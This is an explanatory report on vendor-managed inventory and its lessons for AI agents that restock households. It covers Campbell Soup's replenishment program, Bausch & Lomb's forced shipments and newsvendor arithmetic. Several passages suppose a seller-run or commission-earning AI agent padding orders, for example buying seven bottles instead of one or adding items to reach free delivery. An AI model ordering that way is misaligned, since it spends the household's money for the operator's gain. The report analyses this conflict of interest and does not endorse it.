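# Lessons from vendor-managed inventory for AI agents that replenish on a user's behalf

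## What vendor-managed inventory is and how it resembles an AI agent that reorders for a household

Vendor-managed inventory (VMI) is an arrangement in which a supplier decides when to restock a business customer and how much to send. Under VMI, a detergent maker checks how much detergent a supermarket has, works out how much more it will need, and sends it without waiting for an order. In the ordinary arrangement, retailer-managed inventory, the supermarket tracks its own stock and places orders, which the detergent maker fills.

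A detergent maker earns money on every bottle it ships, so it has a conflict of interest if it also decides how much a shop orders. Manufacturers and shops have dealt with this problem since the 1980s, and studies, contracts and disputes from that time show what goes wrong and what has kept it in check. Households are beginning to face the same problem, because a replenishment agent (software, here usually an AI model with access to a shop and a payment method) can restock their cupboards without asking them each time.

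### One item in one shop

Under vendor-managed inventory, a shop that sells detergent has its computer regularly send the supplier the number of bottles in stock and the number sold. In SAP's *Vendor-Managed Inventory (VMI)*, a guide to the company's business software, the customer sends its current stock along with either past sales or its own sales forecast. The message travels by electronic data interchange (EDI), a set of standard formats for exchanging data between firms' computers. Customers typically send the sales data several times a week and sometimes daily, according to Infor's *Purchase Entry VMI Product Activity Data EDI 852 Report overview*, a manual from another software maker.

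The supplier then decides when to ship and how much. *Vendor Managed Inventory and bullwhip reduction in a two level supply chain* (Disney and Towill, 2003) gives a rule for this. The supplier's software keeps a running average of daily sales, F, which gives the most weight to recent days. It multiplies F by a constant, G, to get the re-order point, R = G × F. G is large enough to cover the days a delivery takes and to keep the shelf reliably full. The two firms also agree on an order-up-to level, O. When stock falls below R, the supplier ships O − R bottles.

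Suppose the shop sells 10 bottles a day, G is 4 and O is 100. Then R is 40, and on the day the stock drops to 38 the supplier sends 60 bottles. If average sales rise to 12 a day, R rises to 48, and the supplier adds the extra eight bottles to the demand it plans for. The sales forecast therefore matters a good deal, and under SAP's scheme the supplier can make that forecast.

Vendor-managed inventory (VMI) reverses the usual order of paperwork. The supplier's system creates a sales order and sends the shop an order acknowledgment, which would normally confirm an order the shop had already placed. The shop's system then converts the acknowledgment into a purchase order. In Infor's version, the shop's system can create a numbered but empty purchase order, and the supplier adds the lines. X12, the body behind the American EDI standards, describes the purchase order process as the step that establishes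 the legal contract between buyer and seller, so under VMI the seller fills in the document that commits the buyer.

The supplier sends a ship notice, then the truck, then an invoice for 60 bottles. *The impact of Vendor Managed Inventory on transport operations* (Disney, Potter and Gardner, 2003) explains that, unlike in ordinary trade, the customer sends the supplier sales and stock figures instead of orders.

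### Deciding, owning and seeing

In the example, the supplier decides the order, the shop owns the bottles from the moment they arrive, and both firms see the data. Other arrangements called VMI differ on these points. Marquès, Thierry and colleagues (2010), in *A review of Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI)*, counted 26 expressions that researchers use to describe VMI. Some of the researchers they reviewed equate VMI with consignment, in which the supplier owns the goods on the customer's premises and the customer pays only when it sells or uses them. Researchers do agree that the supplier takes over responsibility for managing the customer's stock. Vitasek (2013), in *Supply Chain Management Terms and Glossary*, likewise defines VMI by who sets the size and timing of orders, and adds that it may or may not involve consignment.

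In *Three Essays on Vendor Managed Inventory in Supply Chains*, Gümüş (2006) distinguishes who decides on replenishment from who owns the stock, and describes companies that combine the two in different ways. Parmalat Canada, a dairy company, uses plain VMI, deciding when and how much to ship to its VMI customers, who own the goods once they arrive. Tepe Home, a Turkish home-improvement chain, places its own orders with small, unknown brands but pays only when the goods sell. The Turkish food company Eti combines supplier ordering with delayed payment. Its supplier agreed to build a depot on Eti's site and handle the ordering, and Eti pays when it takes material out for a production line. At Arçelik's compressor plant in Eskişehir, a supplier's representatives periodically check stock levels, but Arçelik places its own orders and does not want VMI, partly because it does not want to share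 the information involved.

| Arrangement | Who decides the order | Who owns the stock on the customer's premises | What the supplier sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer-managed inventory | Customer | Customer | Orders only | Ordinary trade |
| Shared information, customer orders | Customer | Customer | Some sales or stock data | Arçelik |
| Plain VMI | Supplier | Customer | Sales and stock | Parmalat Canada |
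| Consignment alone | Customer | Supplier | Need not see anything | Tepe Home's small brands |
| VMI with consignment | Supplier | Supplier | Sales and stock | Eti |

Ownership determines who pays for a bottle while it sits unused. In Gümüş's model of plain VMI, the supplier takes over the cost of placing orders, while each firm still pays to keep its own stock. Under consignment, the customer still provides the space, but the supplier's money is tied up in the goods. According to Gümüş, this affects how much the supplier wants to send. A supplier under plain VMI may want to send large loads because full trucks are cheaper, so the customer has to decide whether to set a limit. A supplier that also owns the stock may prefer smaller loads even without a limit.

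Definitions of consignment vary. In *The problem with programs* (MHL News, 2004), the supply chain writer David Taylor describes the supplier under consignment as both owning the goods and deciding the shipments. He sees Walmart's practice of paying for VMI goods only when shoppers buy them as a return to consignment. In this report, consignment refers only to ownership and payment, regardless of who places the order.

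Sharing data with a supplier carries risks even for a customer that still makes every decision itself. Hau Lee and Seungjin Whang, whose research Stanford GSB (1999) summarised, gave the example of two competing retailers that each send the same supplier a ten-week demand forecast. The forecast may reveal a coming promotion, and if the supplier passes that information on, the retailers could use it to avoid competing on price.

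### Holding cost, stockouts and overstocking

Stock control terms apply equally well to a cupboard and a warehouse. For example, a household might use one $10 bottle of detergent a month.

A stockout is running out before the next delivery arrives, a definition close to the one in a McGraw Hill textbook glossary. The fill rate is the share of demand that stock on hand can meet. If a household wants to do 20 loads of washing in a month but the detergent runs out after 18, with no replacement until the month is over, the fill rate is 90 percent. The other two loads go unwashed, or someone pays more for detergent at a corner shop.

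Holding cost covers the money tied up in stock, the space it takes, and the chance that it spoils or becomes useless. For most families, the holding cost of detergent is small because it keeps well, though any leftover bottles would become worthless if the family switched to a machine that takes capsules. The holding cost of yoghurt is high after a week or two because it spoils.

A household is overstocked when it holds more than is worth the holding cost, given expected demand, so the number of bottles alone cannot show whether it is overstocked. Suppose a household uses one bottle a month, keeping a bottle costs 20 cents a month, and the shop takes $1 off every bottle bought today. The second bottle is worth buying because it waits one month, which costs 20 cents, and saves $1. The sixth waits five months and costs exactly the $1 it saves. The seventh costs $1.20 to keep, so buying it overstocks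 the household. If a teenager leaves home and each bottle now lasts two months, overstocking starts at the fourth bottle, which would also wait six months. Without the discount, the only extra bottle worth having is one that guards against a late delivery.

The shop receives $9 for the seventh bottle on the day of the order, while the household bears the $1.20 holding cost. The shop may lose a later sale, since the family will skip an order at some point, but it gets the money sooner and the cupboard has less room for anyone else's detergent. A supplier under plain VMI is in the same position with a supermarket.

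### Where the practice came from

The idea predates the computers that made it cheap to carry out. Disney and Towill trace it to a 1958 book on production control, in which Magee considered who should control a stock of goods, its user or its supplier. Magee thought both had a legitimate interest. He proposed that the user set a minimum and a maximum, and that the supplier keep the stock anywhere between them.

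Clothing firms built the first of the large industry programmes, quick response, in the 1980s. As Taylor describes it, electronic tills recorded sales and sent them to suppliers over EDI, and the suppliers shipped garments daily with price tags already attached. Continuous replenishment came later in the decade and added VMI and joint forecasting. Grocers started their own version, efficient consumer response, in 1993, and organised replenishment by groups of products that shoppers regard as interchangeable.

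Procter & Gamble (P&G) did most to make vendor-managed inventory routine. Clark's Harvard Business School case *Procter & Gamble* (1995) dates the first trial to 1985, when a medium-sized grocery chain began sending P&G daily figures on what its warehouse had shipped to each store, and P&G worked out how much to send. A trial with a large discount chain's nappies followed in 1986. In April 1988 P&G began to place orders automatically for another chain, at first from figures that arrived by fax and telephone. The two companies also replaced promotions with a constant allowance, so the retailer no longer had a reason to stock up during a sale. Clark does not name the chain, but 1988 is also the year in which Ralph Drayer, a P&G vice president, sold the system to Walmart, according to *It All Began with Drayer*, CIO's interview with him. The magazine puts the beginnings earlier, in 1980, with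 a P&G team that went on to ship Pampers nappies to the St Louis grocer Schnucks without waiting for orders. By July 1994 P&G had 47 such customers, and more than 26 percent of its sales volume went through the system.

### Three household arrangements

A household that lets software restock its detergent has handed over the same decision that the supermarket handed to P&G. The consequences depend on who runs the software and who pays that operator, and there are three basic cases. In the example used for each, the agent has to choose between ordering one bottle and seven.

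A seller's agent is a replenishment agent run by the shop or manufacturer that profits from the order. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is one when it buys from Amazon. A shop that makes $2 on each bottle of detergent makes $14 if the agent orders seven. This arrangement has the same structure as plain VMI, because the seller decides what to order, while the household owns the goods once they arrive and bears the holding cost. Under consignment, the shop would still own the detergent in the cupboard and would charge the household for each wash.

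A shop's agent usually has less information about the customer's stock than a VMI supplier does. The supplier receives the customer's stock figures, and Disney and Towill do not count an arrangement as true VMI without them. The agent normally has a record of what the household bought from that shop, but not of how much is left or what was bought elsewhere, unless the user or a device reports it. Bargaining power also differs. In the companies Gümüş looked at, supplier and customer had almost equal power under VMI, and the customer was usually the stronger one where it had obtained consignment, whereas a family buying detergent from a large online shop has less power than the shop.

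An independent agent is a replenishment agent run by a firm that does not sell the goods. Some of these firms earn commission or advertising income from sellers. At a 5 percent commission on a $9 bottle of detergent, the firm earns 45 cents from one bottle and $3.15 from seven, so it gains from a larger order, as a seller does. It has no stock to clear or brand of its own to promote, but if one brand pays 10 percent and an equally priced one pays 5, it earns more by choosing the first. Advertising may bring in money whether or not the household buys. The firm that decides what to order is therefore a third party with a stake in the sale, whereas plain VMI involves only two firms.

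The remaining case is an independent agent that only the user pays. If the fee is a flat $5 a month, the firm that runs the agent earns the same from one bottle as from seven, and the same from every brand. This arrangement is close to retailer-managed inventory, with the household in the position of a shop that has hired a buyer. If the firm instead charged the user a percentage of spending, it would again earn more from seven bottles than from one, even though no seller had paid it.

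A household can give any agent it uses a mandate, a recorded permission that states what the agent may buy, at what price and within what limits. A mandate that allows no more than two bottles of detergent in the cupboard sets the same kind of limit as Magee's maximum.

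## Campbell Soup and a study of distributors: stock fell when the supplier took over ordering

Grocers that let Campbell Soup decide their orders in the early 1990s cut the soup in their warehouses by about half and ran out slightly less often. *Beyond Information Sharing* (Dong, Dresner and Yao, 2014) also found that distributors held less stock when suppliers placed the orders, though the fall was only 7 percent. Stock fell even though suppliers have reasons to send too much. A manufacturer that restocks a shop gains from extra sales, as does a shop that restocks a household. The manufacturer also wants plenty of its own brand on the shelf because shoppers who find it sold out may buy another, according to *Retailer- vs. Vendor-Managed Inventory and Brand Competition*, a theoretical paper.

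It is hard to tell how much of Campbell's result came from the supplier's control. Campbell also fixed its wholesale price and began collecting daily data in the same programme, and either change could have lowered stock even if Campbell had not taken over ordering.

### What Campbell changed

Under its continuous replenishment programme, Campbell shipped soup from its own warehouses to each retailer's distribution centre, the warehouse from which the retailer restocks its stores. *Campbell Soup's Continuous Replenishment Program* (Cachon and Fisher, 1997) describes the terms. The retailer paid a constant wholesale price, though it could still run promotions for its shoppers. Every weekday morning it reported to Campbell its warehouse stock and the quantities its stores had asked for. Each day Campbell set a minimum stock level for each product and shipped enough to bring any product below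 its minimum back up to it. Trucks left only when full, so Campbell added more soup whenever an order came up short of a truckload.

The constant price alone could have lowered stock, whoever placed the orders. Like Procter & Gamble's constant allowance, it removed the discounts that encouraged retailers to stock up.

In early tests with four retailers, stock in the distribution centres fell by 50 percent, while service (the fill rate) rose from 98.7 to 99.5 percent. Campbell did not track its own stock during these tests because it thought the programme was too small to affect its operations. The data it gave the two researchers also leave out the soup on store shelves.

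Campbell gave up some sales to get this result. When a retailer's stock falls from four weeks' sales to two, Campbell ships two weeks' less soup once, then ships what the stores use. A supplier under pressure to raise this quarter's sales would not want that, but Campbell aimed to keep each retailer's stock as low as it could while filling 99 percent of demand for every product.

### Better rules, tested on half a year of orders

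In 1993 Cachon and Fisher began a Campbell-sponsored project to see whether better rules could cut stock further. Campbell gave them a year of daily records from four retailers' distribution centres. They left out seasonal and new products, which are hard to forecast and made up less than 13 percent of demand, leaving between 128 and 171 products per retailer. They used the first 182 days to set the constants in their rules, then simulated managing the warehouses with those rules for the rest of the year.

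The forecast treats each day of the week separately, because stores take more soup on Tuesdays than on other days. Next Tuesday's forecast starts from last Tuesday's forecast and moves 31 percent of the way towards what the stores asked for. If last Tuesday's forecast was 100 cases and the stores asked for 120, next Tuesday's is 106.2. The rule excludes promotion days so that one big sale does not inflate the following week's forecast.

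The software then works out a re-order point, R, for each product:

R = forecast demand over the next (2 + Δ) days + M × σ × √(2 + Δ)

The 2 is the number of days between Campbell's decision to ship soup and the soup being ready for use. Δ adds two to four days, depending on the retailer, because a shipment may have to wait until there is enough to fill a truck. σ is the standard deviation of past forecast errors, so a product with erratic sales gets a larger reserve than one with steady sales. A higher M also means a larger reserve. M was 3 for two of the retailers and 1.5 for the other two, and rose to 4 for any product in the month after a promotion, when demand is more variable. To choose M and Δ, Cachon and Fisher tested every combination in a grid on the first half-year and kept the one that needed the least stock while filling at least 99.5 percent of demand. Disney and Towill's rule,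 R = G × F, has no separate term for how erratic a product's sales are.

Suppose a soup sells 100 cases a day, σ is 20, Δ is 2 and M is 3. Forecast demand over four days is 400 cases, the reserve is 3 × 20 × 2 = 120, and R is 520. The warehouse has 330 cases, counting those already on the road and subtracting any still owed to stores. A pallet holds 60 cases, so it takes four pallets to bring stock above R.

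Each pallet's priority is the shortfall that remains before that pallet is loaded. The four pallets score 190, 130, 70 and 10. The software ranks the pallets of all the soups together and loads the highest scores first, until the truck is full at about 20 pallets. If 23 pallets qualify, one truck leaves and the three least urgent pallets wait. If only 17 qualify, no truck leaves that day. Campbell's own programme would have added three pallets to fill the truck, and the retailer would have paid to keep soup that it did not yet need. Similarly, an online shop's agent that adds a bottle of detergent to reach the minimum for free delivery leaves a household with detergent that it does not yet need.

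Promotions need separate treatment because they are almost impossible to predict from ordinary sales. About half the products had at least one promotion during the year. Roughly three quarters of promotions lasted three days or less, and more than half raised demand to more than 15 standard deviations above the product's daily median. Without notice of promotions, Campbell would have had to keep 70 days' average sales in a retailer's warehouse to cover 99 percent of promotion demand. The programme therefore requires the retailer to tell Campbell when a promotion starts and ends and how much it expects to sell. The nearest household equivalent is a week with six guests, which an agent cannot predict from past purchases.

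Cachon and Fisher forecast each promotion from the product's median daily demand, the retailer's own forecast and the size of the product's earlier promotions. They used the highest stock level in the five days before the promotion in place of the retailers' forecasts, which were missing from the records, and inferred the promotions from spikes in demand. Their rule sets stock high enough to fill 99 percent of promotion demand, with an allowance for forecast error. In the test half-year, it left about 50 percent less soup at the end of a product's first promotion than Campbell's programme did, and 23 percent less after later promotions.

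The table converts the stock turns in the paper (yearly sales divided by average stock) into days of sales held in the warehouse.

| Retailer | Days of stock before the programme (estimate) | Days of stock under Campbell's programme | Days of stock under the new rules | Fill rate, Campbell's programme | Fill rate, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 14 | 11 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
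| 3 | 46 | 23 | 13 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 29 | 14 | 11 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On average, the new rules left 33 percent less stock than Campbell's programme and 66 percent less than the retailers had held before it. The 33 percent figure is more reliable because it compares the rules with stock that Campbell recorded. Nobody had measured the earlier level at these retailers over the same period, so Cachon and Fisher calculated it from Campbell's estimate that it had removed about half their stock. The fill rate dropped slightly at two of the four retailers, which may explain part of the reduction there.

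They valued the 66 percent cut in stock at about 1.2 percent of the cost of the goods, assuming that keeping stock for a year costs 25 percent of its value. Retailer 1, for example, held about 8 percent of a year's purchases at any one time, which cost it about 2 percent of those purchases. Removing two thirds of the stock saves about 1.3 percent. This was a large saving for the grocery trade, where profit margins were usually below 3 percent.

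When the researchers ran the rules at different service targets, stock rose only gradually until the target reached about 99.5 percent, then rose sharply. A customer could therefore have both low stock and few stockouts with a target up to about that level. Lowering the target to 95 percent would save less stock than some people at Campbell had believed.

### Could the retailers have done it themselves?

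Cachon and Fisher pointed out that a retailer could have applied these rules itself and sent Campbell an order each day, with exactly the same result. They concluded that vendor management was not responsible for the reductions in their study. They did not claim that it never matters. Campbell might use the daily data to divide scarce soup among retailers or to plan production, and their simulation covered neither.

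The argument is sound as far as the simulation goes, but it does not explain why the retailers held so much soup before the programme began, when they already had their own sales figures. They may have bought some of it ahead at a discount. It is also possible that nobody at the retailers had time to work out a separate re-order point for every soup, whereas Campbell had only its own products to watch. If so, handing over the decision helped because Campbell did the calculations that the retailers had not.

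A household is in much the same position. It could count its own bottles and reorder at the right time, but mostly does not. An independent agent that only the user pays could apply Cachon and Fisher's rules as well as a shop's agent could. Either agent would need to know what is in the cupboard, just as Campbell got stock levels from its customers every weekday.

### Separating the decision from the data

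Clark and Hammond's *Reengineering Channel Reordering Processes to Improve Total Supply-Chain Performance* (1997) provides the main evidence for vendor management in the grocery trade. Cachon and Fisher cited it as a reason for caution about their own conclusion. Clark and Hammond found that products on continuous replenishment had 50 to 100 percent higher stock turns than products that retailers ordered in the traditional way, which means a third to a half less stock for the same sales. That is close to what Campbell reported from its first tests. Retailers that switched to EDI but kept their old ordering process saw no statistically significant improvement in stock levels or warehouse stockouts.

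This shows that sending the same orders by computer achieves little, but not that the supplier has to make the decision. A retailer using EDI may still calculate its orders with its old rules, and its supplier may see only the orders. Continuous replenishment introduced new rules, shared stock data and a new decision-maker at the same time, along with a constant price at Campbell.

A larger study of Campbell's customers has the same problem. *Research Report. Can EDI Benefit Adopters?*, by Lee, Clark and Tam, analysed daily stock and stockout figures from 31 grocery chains that had joined Campbell's continuous replenishment programme. Inventory turns rose significantly and stockouts fell, so Campbell's results with its first four retailers were not a fluke. But all 31 chains used the same supplier and the same programme, so the study gives little evidence about which part of the programme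 caused the improvement.

Shared data can be valuable even if the customer still places its own orders. *Information Sharing in Supply Chains* examines a consumer goods company that forecast its incoming orders. Adding sales data from further down the chain improved the mean squared error of its forecasts by 7.1 to 81.1 percent, depending on the product. A supplier with better forecasts can keep less safety stock and still give better service. Any estimate of how much supplier control contributes to VMI's results therefore has to subtract the gain from shared data.

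Dong and colleagues used records for individual items to estimate what distributors gained from transferring ordering decisions to the supplier, beyond what they gained from sharing information. On average, the transfer lowered stock by 7 percent, stockouts by 31 percent and the variability of stock by 9 percent. A distributor that held 30 days of stock and ran out of items 100 times a year would then hold about 28 days of stock and run out 69 times.

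The gains may also arrive at different times, with lower stock the main benefit at first and most of the reduction in stockouts more likely to come after the first year. A distributor that judged its supplier on the first few months would therefore miss most of the reduction in stockouts, which is the larger gain.

These estimates depend on how closely the items that suppliers ordered match the items that they did not. Firms do not usually choose items for VMI at random. If they chose their steadiest sellers, which would have needed less stock anyway, the estimate would be too high. It would also be too high if they chose items whose stock had recently risen too high, since some of those would have recovered without VMI. If they chose the items that were hardest to manage, the true effect could be larger than 7 percent. Following the same item before and after the change removes lasting differences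 between items, but not the effect of choosing an item because it was having a bad year.

Even so, the 7 percent makes it doubtful that the supplier's control produced most of Campbell's 50 percent reduction. Distributors and grocery chains are different businesses, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. But if handing over the decision had a similar effect at Campbell, most of the reduction came from the constant price, the daily data and the more careful re-order points.

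*Performance outcomes and success factors of vendor managed inventory (VMI)* (Claassen, van Weele and van Raaij, 2008), a Dutch survey, also suggests that customers benefit mainly from better service, although most managers expected major cost reductions. This fits the 31 percent fall in stockouts and the smaller, 7 percent fall in stock, though the survey covered mainly the buyer's side.

### Where the stock went

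Lower inventory at the customer does not necessarily mean lower inventory overall. James Ginter and Bernard LaLonde of Ohio State University studied 8,000 US corporations, in work that David Taylor summarised in MHL News. They tracked the ratio of each company's inventory value to its cost of goods sold from 1979 to 1999, when retail replenishment programmes spread. They excluded companies with sales below $100 million and those that did not survive all 21 years, and grouped the rest into 14 industries.

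Nine of the 14 industries reduced their total stock, but only five reduced their stock of finished goods, and half increased it significantly. The food products industry, which had sponsored efficient consumer response, ranked last, with increases in every kind of stock. Clothing, where quick response began, ranked second to last. Retailers did better, holding finished goods steady and reducing their other stock.

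Industry totals include companies that never used VMI, and much else changed in 20 years, so these figures cannot show that VMI failed. They do fit Ginter and LaLonde's simpler explanation that large retail chains gained power over their suppliers and demanded small, frequent deliveries, which left the suppliers holding the goods. Taylor called this a shell game. Murphy (2004), in *Whether Building Block or Hurdle, VMI Generates Renewed Interest*, raised the same worry and added that suppliers often pay more for capital than their dominant customers do. In that case, moving the stock to the supplier makes it more expensive to keep.

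Campbell's tests cannot show whether total stock fell or some of it moved back to Campbell, because the company did not measure its own stock. The difference matters less to a household, which is better off if its detergent stays in the shop's warehouse instead of the cupboard, unless the shop raises prices to cover the cost of storing it.

Manufacturers seem to have done well out of VMI despite the extra stock. In *Manufacturer Benefits from Information Integration with Retail Customers*, Kulp, Lee and Ofek report from an extensive survey of the food and consumer packaged goods industry that manufacturers using VMI had higher profit margins. Sharing information alone was more common among manufacturers with average profits than among those below average, but it did not distinguish the most profitable manufacturers from the average ones.

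The survey found only an association between VMI and higher manufacturer margins. VMI may lower a manufacturer's costs by letting it plan production and fill its trucks. Alternatively, manufacturers with strong brands may already have had high margins and found it easier to persuade retailers to hand over the ordering. Higher margins do not prove that manufacturers overstocked their customers, and Campbell's customers held less stock under VMI. But higher margins do mean that a supplier may have its own reasons to want control, even when the customer also benefits.

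### Who joined and who reported the results

Much of the favorable evidence on VMI comes from firms with an interest in it. Campbell paid for Cachon and Fisher's project, supplied the data and estimated the baseline. Yet their published conclusion credited none of the savings to Campbell's control of ordering, which makes the rest of their account easier to trust.

FenderBender's *Wanted*, an article in a trade magazine for car-body repair shops, describes a study by Datalliance, which sells VMI software. The study compared 156 supplier-and-location pairs, involving 21 distributors and 10 suppliers, before and after VMI. The distributors' stock turns rose by 25 percent and their stockouts fell by 31 percent, while the suppliers' sales at the average location rose by 24 percent. The 31 percent happens to match Dong and colleagues' estimate, but Datalliance did not separate the effect of the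 supplier's control from that of anything else that had changed.

The sales figure also affects how to read the turns figure, because stock turns are sales divided by stock. If sales rise by 24 percent and turns rise by 25 percent, stock falls by only about 1 percent (1.24 ÷ 1.25 is 0.99). This estimate is rough, because averages across many locations do not divide exactly and the two figures may not cover the same goods. Still, a distributor could report much faster turns while holding as much stock as before, if it sold more of the supplier's goods. Datalliance's *Business Results of Vendor Managed Inventory* (2023), which draws on data from more than 500 distributor sites, does list lower inventories among the benefits of VMI, along with increased sales.

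It is harder to find evidence on customers who tried VMI and gave it up. Zachariassen, de Haas and Bürkland (2014), in *Vendor Managed Inventory*, cite a claim by Tyan and Wee that only three or four companies in ten succeed with VMI and that the rest abandon it. If that is even roughly right, a study of customers still in a programme will overstate how well VMI is likely to work for a company deciding whether to join. Selection can also bias results in the other direction. Lee, Clark and Tam note that dominant firms often coerce their partners into adopting EDI, and a chain that joins under pressure isn't joining because it expects to gain the most.

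The evidence is also thin. Zachariassen and his co-authors found 71 papers on VMI, of which 44 were mathematical models and only seven tested hypotheses with quantitative data. Some of those seven examined why firms do or don't adopt VMI, and did not measure what happened to stock. In one case study, a team audited two VMI schemes that ran short of materials rather than overstocking, and blamed poor collaboration between the firms.

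Field research from the 2020s has focused more on differences between suppliers. In *Vendor-managed inventory in fresh-food supply chains*, Post (2020) found that the best way to use VMI depends strongly on the supplier's products, processes and organisation. He recommends giving suppliers real freedom to take control, while the retailer coaches them so that they do not invest too much or too little.

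van den Bogaert and van Jaarsveld (2022), in *Vendor-managed inventory in practice*, studied the 47 VMI suppliers of a large high-tech manufacturer. Each supplier had to keep stock between a lower and an upper limit, but suppliers did this in different ways, and their aims did not fully match the manufacturer's. The researchers sorted them into four types by looking at how stock had moved in the past. In a simulation with the company's data, setting limits to suit each type cut costs by 4 to 6 percent without reducing service, compared with a method that ignored the differences. The manufacturer could do this because it had a record of its own stock for every supplier. A household that wanted to check on its agent in the same way would need a record of what had been in the cupboard.

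## Bausch and Lomb and Spartan Stores: who pays for unsold goods

Campbell chose to keep its customers' stock low, but in 1993 Bausch & Lomb, an American maker of contact lenses and sunglasses, pressed its distributors to take far more lenses than they could sell. In 1994 it had to take many of them back. Spartan Stores, a grocery wholesaler in Michigan, ended its VMI programme because stock in the shops ran too low, especially during promotions.

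Sainathan and Groenevelt's *Vendor Managed Inventory Contracts* uses both cases to introduce a mathematical model of who should pay for unsold goods. In the model, a supplier that chooses the quantity ships too much if the customer pays on delivery, and too little if the supplier bears the whole cost of unsold goods. The two cases are weaker evidence than the model, because Bausch & Lomb had no formal VMI programme, and the idea that Spartan's suppliers held back because they owned the unsold goods is Sainathan and Groenevelt's hypothesis.

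### 1.8 million contact lenses

Sainathan and Groenevelt, citing Businessweek, describe how Bausch and Lomb kept supplying sunglasses to distributors and retailers to meet its sales targets. By 1994 almost nine months' worth of stock had built up, and the company had to take back the excess.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that Bausch & Lomb had forced contact lenses on its distributors. The company accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (1997), the contact lens division had met its sales goals for 48 months in a row before it fell behind in the autumn of 1993. It caught up by selling distributors a large batch of traditional lenses, which people wear for six months or more, at $6 each. Most distributors then had enough lenses for the rest of the year, but the division still had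 a fourth-quarter target to meet.

In December, less than two weeks before the financial year ended, the division told its distributors to buy all its remaining lenses, about 1.8 million. Staff divided them according to each distributor's share of past sales, without trying to find out how many each wanted. The division estimated that some distributors might need two years to sell their allocation, and the market for these lenses was shrinking. The price was $11.90 a lens, almost double the September price. Opticians who bought directly from the division had paid an average of $7.46 that year, so a distributor would have struggled to resell at a profit. The division asked one distributor with a net worth of about $600,000 to buy $2.5 million worth. Distributors that declined risked losing their authorised status.

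The division did have a commercial reason for the programme. It wanted distributors to take over the traditional lenses so that its own sales force could concentrate on disposable ones. It promised to send the distributors new customers, but few came.

Two of the 32 distributors refused to take part, and most of the others would not sign the promissory notes the division had prepared. Sales staff assured many of them, in writing or orally, that they could return unsold lenses or renegotiate payment later. These distributors accounted for about $13 million of the programme's $22 million in sales. When some said they had no room, staff arranged outside warehouses, sometimes at the division's expense. In a separate court complaint, the SEC (1997) alleged that a regional sales director had granted return rights himself and told others to do the same. Senior managers did not know about the return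 rights when the company published its accounts.

In June 1994 most distributors said they could not make the large final payment, and in October Bausch & Lomb decided to take back a substantial share of the lenses. The SEC concluded that many of the December sales were in substance consignments, so the company should not have counted the $22 million as revenue for 1993.

The SEC's findings on sunglasses concern a different offence, fictitious sales. Staff in Hong Kong shipped sunglasses to warehouses, or to customers who had agreed to hold them without paying, and recorded them as sold. These sales do not show that a supplier overstocked anyone.

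Distributors also held too many sunglasses. In its *Form 10-K/A* (1996), an amended annual report for 1994, Bausch & Lomb estimated that reducing distributors' excess stock had cost it at least $50 million of that year's sunglass sales and $25 million of its contact lens sales. It blamed the excess on weaker demand than it had expected and its own promotions to the trade. The filing is consistent with the kind of problem Businessweek described for sunglasses, but contact lenses are the best-documented case of the supplier setting the quantity.

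Sainathan and Groenevelt argue that Bausch & Lomb was in effect practising VMI because it determined the size and timing of shipments, but this is only partly true of the lenses. The division set the quantities, but it had to call a meeting and persuade 32 distributors to accept them, and the distributors used the meeting to bargain. Under VMI the customer agrees in advance to let the supplier decide, so a supplier with the same target could have shipped the lenses without a meeting.

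### Empty shelves at Spartan

Sainathan and Groenevelt take their facts about Spartan from a 1996 report by the accounting firm KPMG. A consignment clause made Spartan's suppliers responsible for holding costs, which Sainathan and Groenevelt suggest is partly why the suppliers sent cautious amounts.

This explanation fits the trouble during promotions. Many promotions last only days, as they did at Campbell's retailers, so a supplier that waited to see how well one was going would have had almost no time to send more. It had to guess beforehand. Under consignment, the supplier paid for the unsold goods if it guessed too high, while the shop lost sales if the supplier guessed too low. On ordinary days a supplier can send a little and top it up, so caution about sending too much does less harm.

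Another possible explanation is that suppliers did not know promotions were coming. Campbell required notice of promotions because covering them without it would have taken an enormous amount of stock, which few suppliers would pay to keep on anyone's shelves. Some suppliers also forecast badly. *VMI* (2010), a blog's copy of an older study, reports that Kmart cut its VMI programme from 300 suppliers to 50 because many could not forecast well enough and some items ran out more often.

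The same study attributes Spartan's failure largely to distrust. The company's director of purchasing said that the buyers kept doing their old work, "plus they were monitoring it like crazy", and stepped in whenever something went wrong. If so, VMI saved Spartan little labour, which would have made it easier to give up. The buyers may also have distrusted VMI because shelves were empty, in which case this explanation is compatible with the consignment one.

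According to Supermarket News, Spartan's manager of grocery purchasing told a trade seminar that joint work with Procter & Gamble had cut Spartan's stock of P&G products from $6.5 million to $4.5 million in several months, and he presented this as a success. A cut of about 30 percent helps a wholesaler if shoppers still find what they want. Sainathan and Groenevelt do not compare suppliers that owned their stock at Spartan with suppliers that did not, a comparison needed to tell whether consignment caused the shortages.

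### A season of calendars

Sainathan and Groenevelt use the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many papers to stock. The model applies to anything with one delivery and one selling season.

Suppose a shop sells a wall calendar for $10. The supplier makes it for $4 and charges the shop $7. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and a calendar left over in January is worthless.

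If the shop has Q calendars, and Q is no more than 100, the chance that demand falls short of Q is Q/100. When it does, the shop has Q/2 left over on average. The average number left over across all seasons is therefore Q/100 × Q/2, or Q²/200.

Start with the quantity that is best for the two firms together. The last calendar sells only if demand reaches Q, which has a probability of 1 − Q/100. It is worth making as long as its expected revenue covers its cost of $4, so the best quantity is where

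10 × (1 − Q/100) = 4, which gives Q = 60.

With 60 calendars, an average of 42 sell and 18 are left over. The firms take in $420, spend $240 making the calendars and are left with a combined $180. In Sainathan and Groenevelt's general version, at the best quantity, the chance that demand falls short of it equals (p − c)/(p − s), where p is the retail price, c the production cost and s the amount recovered from each unsold item. In this example, the ratio is 6/10.

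**The shop orders.** The shop pays $7 for each calendar, so it orders 30, the quantity at which 10 × (1 − Q/100) = 7. It sells 25.5 on average, takes in $255, pays $210 and keeps $45. The supplier makes $3 on each of the 30 calendars, or $90. Together they make $135, which is $45 less than they could make. Cachon, one of the two researchers who studied Campbell, explains in his 2003 review, *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, that the shop orders too little because it ignores the profit that a larger order would bring the supplier.

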